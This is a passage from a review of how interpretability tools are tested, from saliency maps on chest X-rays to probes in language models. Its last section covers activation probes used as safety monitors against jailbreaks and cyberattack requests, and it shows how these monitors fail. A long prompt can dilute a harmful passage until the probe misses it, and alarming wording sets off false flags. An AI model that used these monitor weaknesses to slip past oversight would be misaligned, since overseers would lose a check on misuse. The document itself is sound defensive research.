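Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether people could use these explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked them to rate whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group that the classifiers might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the classifiers' predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

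| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. Without a warning, none of the explanations led to a clear rejection. Participants who saw only predictions rated it 4 even after a warning, probably because its predictions looked fine.

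The explanations did have some effect on participants who had not been warned. All three lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. Influential training images seem to have made participants more cautious in general, because the sound network also got a 3. But with SmoothGrad and with TCAV the sound network got a 4, so participants apparently noticed something wrong with the faulty one. A rating in the middle of the scale would probably not have stopped a hospital from using the network, but it might have prompted an auditor to investigate.

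TCAV's success is also limited. It is a single result from one task, and the concept has to be visible and on the list of things to test. Even so, it is the early evidence most relevant to auditing with probes, because it comes from people who had to judge a network using a classifier trained on its activations.

### Chest X-rays with known answers

Hospitals hoped, more specifically, that saliency maps would show doctors where the disease is. Researchers can test this by comparing the maps with regions that radiologists have marked. Arun and colleagues evaluated eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if the brightest pixels cover most of the marked region and little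 else.

They also included a baseline that uses the same map for every X-ray, the average of all the marked regions in the training and validation data.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

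XRAI, a version of integrated gradients that highlights whole regions, was the only method that significantly beat the average map in either collection. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease train a network to do so, although this requires many X-rays that someone has already marked.

In the same study, XRAI failed the model randomization test on both collections, while guided backpropagation passed on both despite its failure in 2018. The plain gradient failed on pneumothorax and passed on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if randomizing the whole network changed a map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Chest X-rays look much alike, which may have made this threshold easy for some methods to reach.

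A second comparison casts doubt on guided backpropagation's pass. On the pneumonia collection, its maps from a random network located the disease about as well as its maps from the trained one. The same was true of integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad's maps were significantly better with the random network. The maps changed when the weights did, but training didn't make them better at locating pneumonia.

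*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods tested, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's. On an easier test, in which the map's brightest pixel only had to fall inside the outline, it did 29 percent worse than the second group. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the second group on two findings, both conditions of the lung tissue.

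The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why these scores are hard to interpret. The networks detected the devices almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest pixel fell on the device only 36 percent of the time. Either the map was wrong or the networks recognised these patients by something else, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell which. Arun and colleagues raise the same problem with pneumothorax, since a network may rely on a chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it, and much of the tube lies outside the outlined area. An accurate map would then get a bad score even though it exposed a serious defect in the network.

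Both studies therefore give good reason not to use saliency maps to show doctors where a disease is, but they give weaker evidence about whether the maps reflect what the network relies on.

### After the criticism

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* brought the findings of Saporta and colleagues to a wider audience. But medical researchers kept using saliency maps. A later paper on chest X-rays, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, describes Grad-CAM and its predecessor as "widely used because they are simple and practical". *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* produced a SHAP map for every X-ray in one of its test sets. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*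 introduced new saliency methods for brain lesions.

Some researchers became more careful about their claims. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* used Grad-CAM and XRAI on a small selection of X-rays in a study of tuberculosis screening for people moving to the United States. Nobody had marked the diseased regions, so the paper calls this step "primarily exploratory". Others continued to test the maps. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* used 191,229 chest X-rays to examine whether subtle changes to an image could produce misleading maps. Its tests included a commercial vendor's research prototype. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* concluded that the maps were difficult to interpret in diagnosing glaucoma.

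In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. He found that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper promotes a competing method, which created an incentive to show Grad-CAM's weaknesses, but that incentive would not easily explain a result of zero in 150. These papers are examples and cannot show how common each practice is. They suggest that the criticism had more effect on how some researchers described and tested the maps than on whether those researchers made them.

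One explanation for this persistence is that researchers judged saliency methods by intuition and accepted a map when it highlighted what they expected to see. Early papers on saliency maps relied on side-by-side pictures, and Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM and XRAI scored below a random mask on chest X-rays by one measure. The paper advises caution about that measure, partly because it disagreed with the researchers' own visual analysis. This caution may have been right, since a second measure also disagreed with the first, but it shows how easily researchers can attribute a bad score to the measure instead of the saliency method.

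The criticism is too broad to describe the whole field. By 2022 researchers had tested saliency maps using axioms, randomization, retraining and planted defects, none of which depends on a map looking sensible.

A more damaging objection is that even an accurate map may add little to what we can learn by studying the network's answers directly. The spurious score in the 2022 study is the kind of test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it identified the faulty networks without any explanation method. But it works only if someone already suspects the tag, so a tool that pointed to unsuspected defects would still be valuable. None of the three kinds of explanation that Adebayo and colleagues tested did this reliably.

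## Language researchers test their probes, 2016 to 2021

While image researchers argued over saliency maps, language researchers had a similar dispute about probes. Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each layer of an image network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared the probes to thermometers that take readings in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a probe on the input misclassified 99 percent of ImageNet photographs. The error fell at almost every later layer and reached 31 percent at the last one.

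The later layers add no information about the photograph, but they make the existing information easier to extract with a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the same picture printed as raw computer code. The code contains all the same information, but nobody could read it quickly. Layers can help in this way even without training. In Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, the probes' error fell from 8 percent in the early layers to 2 percent in the later ones.

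Probes soon became popular for studying language. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, published ten standard tests for networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. One test is to recover the tense of the main verb. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that probes could identify parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. The trained network was clearly better only when the probe had few examples to learn from. Zhang and Bowman also found that the untrained network preserved the identity of each word especially well. This may explain the result, since a probe that recognises the word "dog" can learn to call it a noun even if the network has learned no grammar.

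### Random tags

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise words in this way. They used ELMo, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the rest of the sentence, and trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their control task changes only the tags:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
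2. Draw a random tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often, to match the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever its role in the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
5. Test it on new sentences.

Here is a small vocabulary with three possible tags, used in the sentences "the dogs run" and "dogs love the run".

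| Word | Real tag in "the dogs run" | Real tag in "dogs love the run" | Random tag in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | noun | determiner |
| love | | verb | verb |
| run | verb | noun | noun |

The random tags follow no rule of grammar, but they are consistent. A probe that can recognise "dogs" from its activations, and has memorised that "dogs" goes with "determiner", will be right about "dogs" in every new sentence. It can only guess the tag of a word that did not occur in its training data. The probe's score therefore shows how much it can achieve by recognising words and memorising a tag for each. Hewitt and Liang subtract this score from the score on the real task:

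selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One middle layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One middle layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising random ones. The first column alone gives no reason to prefer the linear probe. Shrinking the middle layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably help.

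Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared trained and untrained networks. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on a network with random weights above ELMo's trained word representations. That small gap alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. The gap in selectivity was larger, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on ELMo could rely less on word identity than the probe on the untrained network, and so had to use something the model had learned.

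This conclusion is plausible, but "had to" is too strong. The probe on the second layer still got about 65 percent of the random tags right, so it could recognise many words. Selectivity also shows only what a probe can memorise, so a probe with low selectivity may still have learned the real task from grammatical information in the activations.

### Objections to the control

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as measuring how much the activations R reveal about the tag T:

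I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A poor probe makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however large the probe is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information.

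Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of the argument, which is that probes have nothing left to discover. Two different sentences will almost certainly produce different activations, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that researchers should measure how easy the information is to extract, and that nobody had yet properly defined ease of extraction.

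Their experiments show why a definition is necessary. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Uncertainty about an English word's tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT, so the information BERT adds from the rest of the sentence contributed only 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the original 3.61. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Basque it did worse, which would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The probes evidently had too few examples to extract all the information in the activations.

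Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task itself. It removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same random tag in the control task. No method can do better on the control task than a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. This is a good argument against treating selectivity as the measure of a good probe, but it is less convincing against using the control task as a warning, because someone who wants to know what a model has learned needs to know how well a word list alone would have done.

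Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They split a probe's average error, measured in bits, into three parts:

error = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, KL, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible predictions from the activations. A low error can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. But KL is never negative, so even an ideal probe cannot extract more information than the activations contain. The formula supports Pimentel and colleagues at least as much as Hewitt and Liang.

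Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that randomizing the tags and randomizing the activations are equivalent in theory. Their proof assumes that the random tags are independent of the activations. That assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each tag depends on the word and the activations encode the word. In an experiment with more than 10,000 probe settings, the correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as agreement because other pairs of measures correlated just as weakly.

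In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested another assumption behind the control task. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe can learn random tags. If so, accuracy on them should not depend much on which network the probe reads. Li and colleagues ran the task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random parameters. They used two ordinary probes and also prompting, in which GPT-2 itself produces the tag after reading a prefix trained for the task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

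| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Larger probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy on random tags fell for all three methods, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. This makes sense because a probe must identify a word to predict its random tag, and words are harder to identify from a fully random GPT-2. Hewitt and Liang, however, had found random tags easier to predict from their untrained network than from the trained one. The results may differ because their untrained network kept ELMo's trained word representations.

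Which method looks best also depends on the control. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, about 20 points compared with 41 for the linear probe. Yet on the random model, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag, so its success on the trained model must come from something GPT-2 learned. Low selectivity can mean that a probe is good at memorising or that the activations preserve words well, and an auditor cannot tell which from the number alone.

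### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a text, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method,

1. Alice sends a small first batch of tags without compressing them,
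2. both train the same probe on the tags sent so far,
3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next batch, and
4. they repeat the last two steps until Bob has every tag.

A tag costs −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it a probability of p, so a confident correct prediction costs very little. With K possible tags and a first batch of t₁ tags, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p

where the sum covers all later tags. The result is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

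With eight words and two possible tags, the first two tags take 1 bit each to encode. If the pattern is simple, the probe might then give each remaining correct tag a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.15 bits per tag, for a total of about 2.9 bits. If the tags are random, the probe might still give the next two correct tags a probability of only 0.5 and reach 0.9 for the last four, for a total of about 4.6 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the one that had to memorise random tags needs a longer message.

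Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy with message length on ELMo's lowest layer, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. A large probe got 93.7 percent of the real tags right and 96.3 percent of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The layer cannot distinguish the noun "run" from the verb, and the random tags never require that distinction. The message lengths gave a more sensible result, 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. The real tags had the shorter message in all ten probe settings, although accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them.

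The method also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a part-of-speech task, a probe scored 97.8 percent on trained ELMo and 95.7 percent on a version with random weights above the lowest layer. The message was about 50 percent longer for the random version, at 294,000 bits compared with 192,000.

Description length comes close to the measure of easy extraction that Pimentel and colleagues wanted, though it still depends on the kind of probe used. A shorter description length shows only that a probe can learn to read the information quickly, and the model may still ignore that information.

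### Encoded and used

Ravichander and colleagues used a probe to recover tense from networks trained on a task where tense could not help. For comparison, they also trained networks on the same number of ordinary sentences. In one design, the probe was almost equally accurate on both, at 82.9 percent for the network trained on ordinary sentences and 82.8 percent for the one trained only on past-tense sentences.

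Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier training on other text had produced for each word. When the researchers trained the model on the full collection of sentences but started with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy in this design fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. A successful probe may therefore reveal something about where a model's parts came from but little about the task the model now performs.

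Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial case in which they knew exactly what information a network needed. The network had to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so it had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the c far better than chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information.

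In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from the model's activations and checking whether the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until a probe did hardly better than guessing the most common label. The repetition matters because information can survive the deletion of one direction, as with the toy probe for harmful requests.

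Deleting anything might damage a model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Property | Probe | Word prediction, intact model | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
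| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt the model's word prediction far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues restored the correct tags and retrained the model's final stage, word prediction recovered fully, which suggests that the missing tags had caused most of the damage. A probe also identified the starts of phrases much more accurately than guessing, which scored 59 percent, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removal, although six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

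The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage. The phrase result also depends on the set-up. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the start of a phrase lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries.

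If a model's answer stays the same after researchers remove some information, that does not prove the model ignores that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way. Later parts of a language model can also partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier part, according to Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Elazar and colleagues' method removes only what a linear probe can read, so the model may still use information stored in a more complicated form.

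### When steering fails

Researchers can also steer a model by pushing its activations along a direction instead of deleting that direction. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried this with probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven language models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. They then took the average difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers, and added positive and negative multiples of it to the activations just before the model began to answer. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models.

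Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the direction plays no part in producing errors or whether they steered badly. They steered at one position and one layer at a time. The probes were also weak, so the directions they found may have been rough estimates.

A more basic problem is that only exactly correct answers counted as success. Suppose a model has never learned who won a certain race, and the probe detects its uncertainty. This signal may well affect whether the model guesses or answers "I don't know", but steering along it cannot supply the winner's name. A fairer test would count how often steering makes the model answer "I don't know" or turns correct answers into wrong ones.

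A result of exactly zero in every condition is also a little suspicious, because each model got well over a hundred questions wrong and one might expect even a random disturbance to correct an occasional answer. Roy and colleagues did not test a direction already known to change answers, so readers cannot tell whether the pushes were too weak or so strong that they ruined the output. Their work is good evidence that this simple method does not correct errors, but weak evidence that the models do not use the information the probes detect.

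The failure also matters less for detection than for control, because a detector only has to identify errors, not correct them. A more serious problem is that in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave to its own answer predicted errors better than the probes did. The probes' remaining advantage was that they could predict an error before the model had written anything.

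Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to find leads and to check whether a model encodes sensitive information, with control tasks as a baseline. They advise against concluding that a property is absent because a probe fails to find it, and against judging a model's safety from probe results.

### Whose labels are random?

Control tasks resemble the data randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps a year earlier. Both use meaningless labels to check whether a tool gives a convincing result for the wrong reason. But Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels used to train the network, while Hewitt and Liang randomized only the labels used to train the probe.

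| Test | What is random | What the researcher trains next | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model randomization test | The network's weights | Nothing | The map stays the same |
| Data randomization test | The label of each image | The network | The map stays the same |
| Probe on an untrained network | The network's weights | The probe | The probe still does well |
| Control task | The tag of each word | The probe | The probe still does well |

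A control task cannot show whether a probe's result depends on what the model has learned. Among older tests of neural networks, it most resembles Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues' experiment on memorising random labels. Probing an untrained network is closer to the model randomization test, but the researcher usually retrains the probe. The new probe can adapt to whatever information the random network preserves, whereas a gradient map has no weights to adjust. Researchers did not turn this comparison into a formal test for auditing probes until 2025 and 2026.

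The two studies also assigned random labels differently. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled them image by image, while Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random tag that a probe could memorise and apply in new sentences. If they had randomised the tag for each occurrence of a word, every probe would have been reduced to guessing on new sentences, and the control could not have distinguished a large probe from a small one.

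This makes the control hard to copy in an audit. Whole requests to a chatbot seldom recur the way words do, so an auditor would have to attach the random labels to something that does recur, such as a topic or a sentence pattern. That choice determines which shortcut the control can detect. Random labels for topics would show how well a probe can memorise topics, but not whether it had learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request.

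Both disputes were also partly about easy tasks. Yona and Greenfeld argued that maps of a digit on a black background look alike because there is only one thing to highlight. In part-of-speech tagging, most English words usually keep the same tag wherever they appear, so a probe can score well with little more than a word list. Good results on such tasks are poor evidence about the tool, so an auditor needs examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

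## Probes enter deployed language models, 2022 to 2026

Language researchers originally built probes to study networks. In 2022 and 2023, Collin Burns, Amos Azaria and others looked for signs of truth and falsehood in language models' activations. Researchers began to treat probes as detectors that could run alongside a model, and AI companies then adopted them, largely because they take little compute to run.

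A language model has to compute its activations to answer at all, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations in each of 46 layers. It needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than the larger monitors in their comparison.

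These figures apply when whoever runs the probe is already running the model. An outside auditor who has only transcripts would first have to run a model on them, which removes most of the saving.

### From research to product

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Separate language models read each conversation and blocked dangerous content. They added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the main model and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

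Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried to get similar protection from the main model's own activations. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, which used 0.6 percent as much computation as the main model. The dangerous part of a long prompt may be a tiny fraction of it, so averaging drowns the signal. Their remedy scores every token and keeps a moving average,

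EMA_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × EMA_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t. The prompt's score is the highest value the average reaches. This probe did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2 percent as much computation as the main model. When a probe like this screened the prompts and passed only the suspicious ones to the most expensive classifier, the cost of the whole system fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

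The 2026 system also scores the model's reply while the model is writing it, which makes training harder. The training labels describe whole conversations, but a conversation that ends harmfully may begin with innocent text. If the probe had to call every token of it harmful, it would learn to suspect innocent openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position by

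w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k)

where z_t is the averaged score at position t and the sum runs over all positions k. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe pays little for calling an innocent opening harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it scored conversations without acting on them. The probe scored all the traffic and sent about 5.5 percent of it to a separate classifier. The final score for those conversations was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic for refusal and used 3.5 percent as much computation as a version of the earlier defence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1 percent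 to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, a larger model.

A rate of 0.05 percent is 500 conversations per million. Even if every flag were wrong, the system would rarely affect ordinary users. But the rate does not show how many harmful conversations the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic also presents the rate as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. In the 2026 paper's comparison, however, the earlier defence refused 0.073 percent of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036 percent, less than the final system. The probe's clearest benefit was reducing compute to about an eighth of what that two-stage system used.

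### Google's test of long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests using almost entirely short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, a shift that is likely in any deployment. The training set contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

The researchers used a separate validation set to choose the best of 100 training runs for each design and to set its threshold. In that choice, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The test set differed from both the training and validation sets. For example, the harmless test prompts came from a different Google product than the harmless training prompts, and the test set had only coding prompts, while the validation set had only non-coding ones. Experts also supplied harmless questions that resemble attacks,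 such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

The researchers made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data.

The designs differ mainly in how they combine tokens. If x_j is the list of activations for token j and n is the number of tokens, the mean-pooled linear probe computes

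f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

The other designs first pass x_j through a small neural network, which gives y_j. They then use several "heads", each with its own learned weights. In an attention probe, v_h determines how harmful head h rates a token and q_h determines how much that token counts:

f = Σ_h [Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) × (v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)]

MultiMax keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

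f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The fourth design, the maximum of rolling means, takes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

f = max_t [Σ_j a_j v_j / Σ_j a_j], with j running from t − 9 to t

Here a_j is the token's attention weight and v_j its score.

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags anything above zero. For simplicity, each design has one head and assigns these same token scores. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each harmful token about 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one.

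| Design | Score, 100-token prompt | Score, 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| MultiMax | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5.0 | 5.0 |

For the short prompt, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2, just enough for a flag. In the long prompt, 899,980 harmless tokens outweigh the same passage. With attention, it takes a longer prompt to dilute the passage, but even a weight of 3,000 is too small to offset this many harmless tokens.

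Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above zero by accident, MultiMax raises a false alarm on about one in 10,000 harmless prompts of 100 tokens, but on 59 percent of harmless prompts of 900,000 tokens. A rolling mean is a compromise. If ten tokens get equal attention, one stray score of 5 among nine scores of −1 averages −0.4 and raises no alarm.

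The measured error rates, in percent, follow this pattern:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
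| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model with instructions | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 |

The linear probe missed about one attack in seven on short prompts and nearly all of them on long prompts, a failure that testing only on short prompts would not have predicted. On long inputs, attention probes raised no false alarms but missed 88 percent of attacks, although the paper says at one point that they raise too many false alarms on such inputs.

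The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear probes because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training procedure for larger probes. On a group of public datasets, their linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary linear classifier from earlier work reached 0.94. Better training might have reduced the linear probe's errors on short prompts but would not have removed the dilution. The researchers chose the rolling-mean design after comparing test results, so its reported error rates may be slightly too low.

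Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The ordinary attention probe was among the best designs on the public datasets, where training and test examples came from the same source, and its weakness appeared only when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

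When a language model judges only the prompts with middling probe scores, an arrangement called a cascade, the average cost per prompt is

cost = cost of probe + share passed on × cost of language model

If the probe uses one ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model and passes 3 percent of prompts on to it, the cascade uses about 3 percent as much compute as running the language model on every prompt.

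On a weighted error measure, the rolling-mean probe scored 2.64 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04 percent. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade, in which the probe passes some prompts to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The cascade can improve on Flash because the two models make different mistakes. Past a certain point, passing more prompts to Flash made the results worse.

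The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives the share of prompts passed on as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. A cost of one-fiftieth fits the lower figure better, unless those prompts were unusually short. The error bars also overlap widely. The evidence that the cascade roughly matches Flash for far less money is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

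Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. A cascade still depends on the probe in its first stage, because an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model. Determined attackers remain a problem for all of these systems.

### Unfamiliar wording

Prompts also change in wording and subject. Wang and colleagues, whose probes flagged harmless questions phrased like harmful ones, also tested the probes on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of these questions, and 5 to 21 percent of an unfamiliar collection of ordinary instructions. McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. It made a similar error, flagging a question about collecting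 a food delivery through an emergency exit but not the same question without the word "emergency".

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only one harmful and one harmless collection, which makes failure on other collections more likely. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections and tested each probe on one left out of its training. They cite earlier work in which a classifier's AUROC was 0.08 to 0.16 lower on left-out collections than on familiar ones. That loss is substantial, but much smaller than the near-total failures Wang and colleagues sometimes saw. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, because a probe can rank unfamiliar harmful prompts above harmless ones and still score them all below a threshold set on other data.

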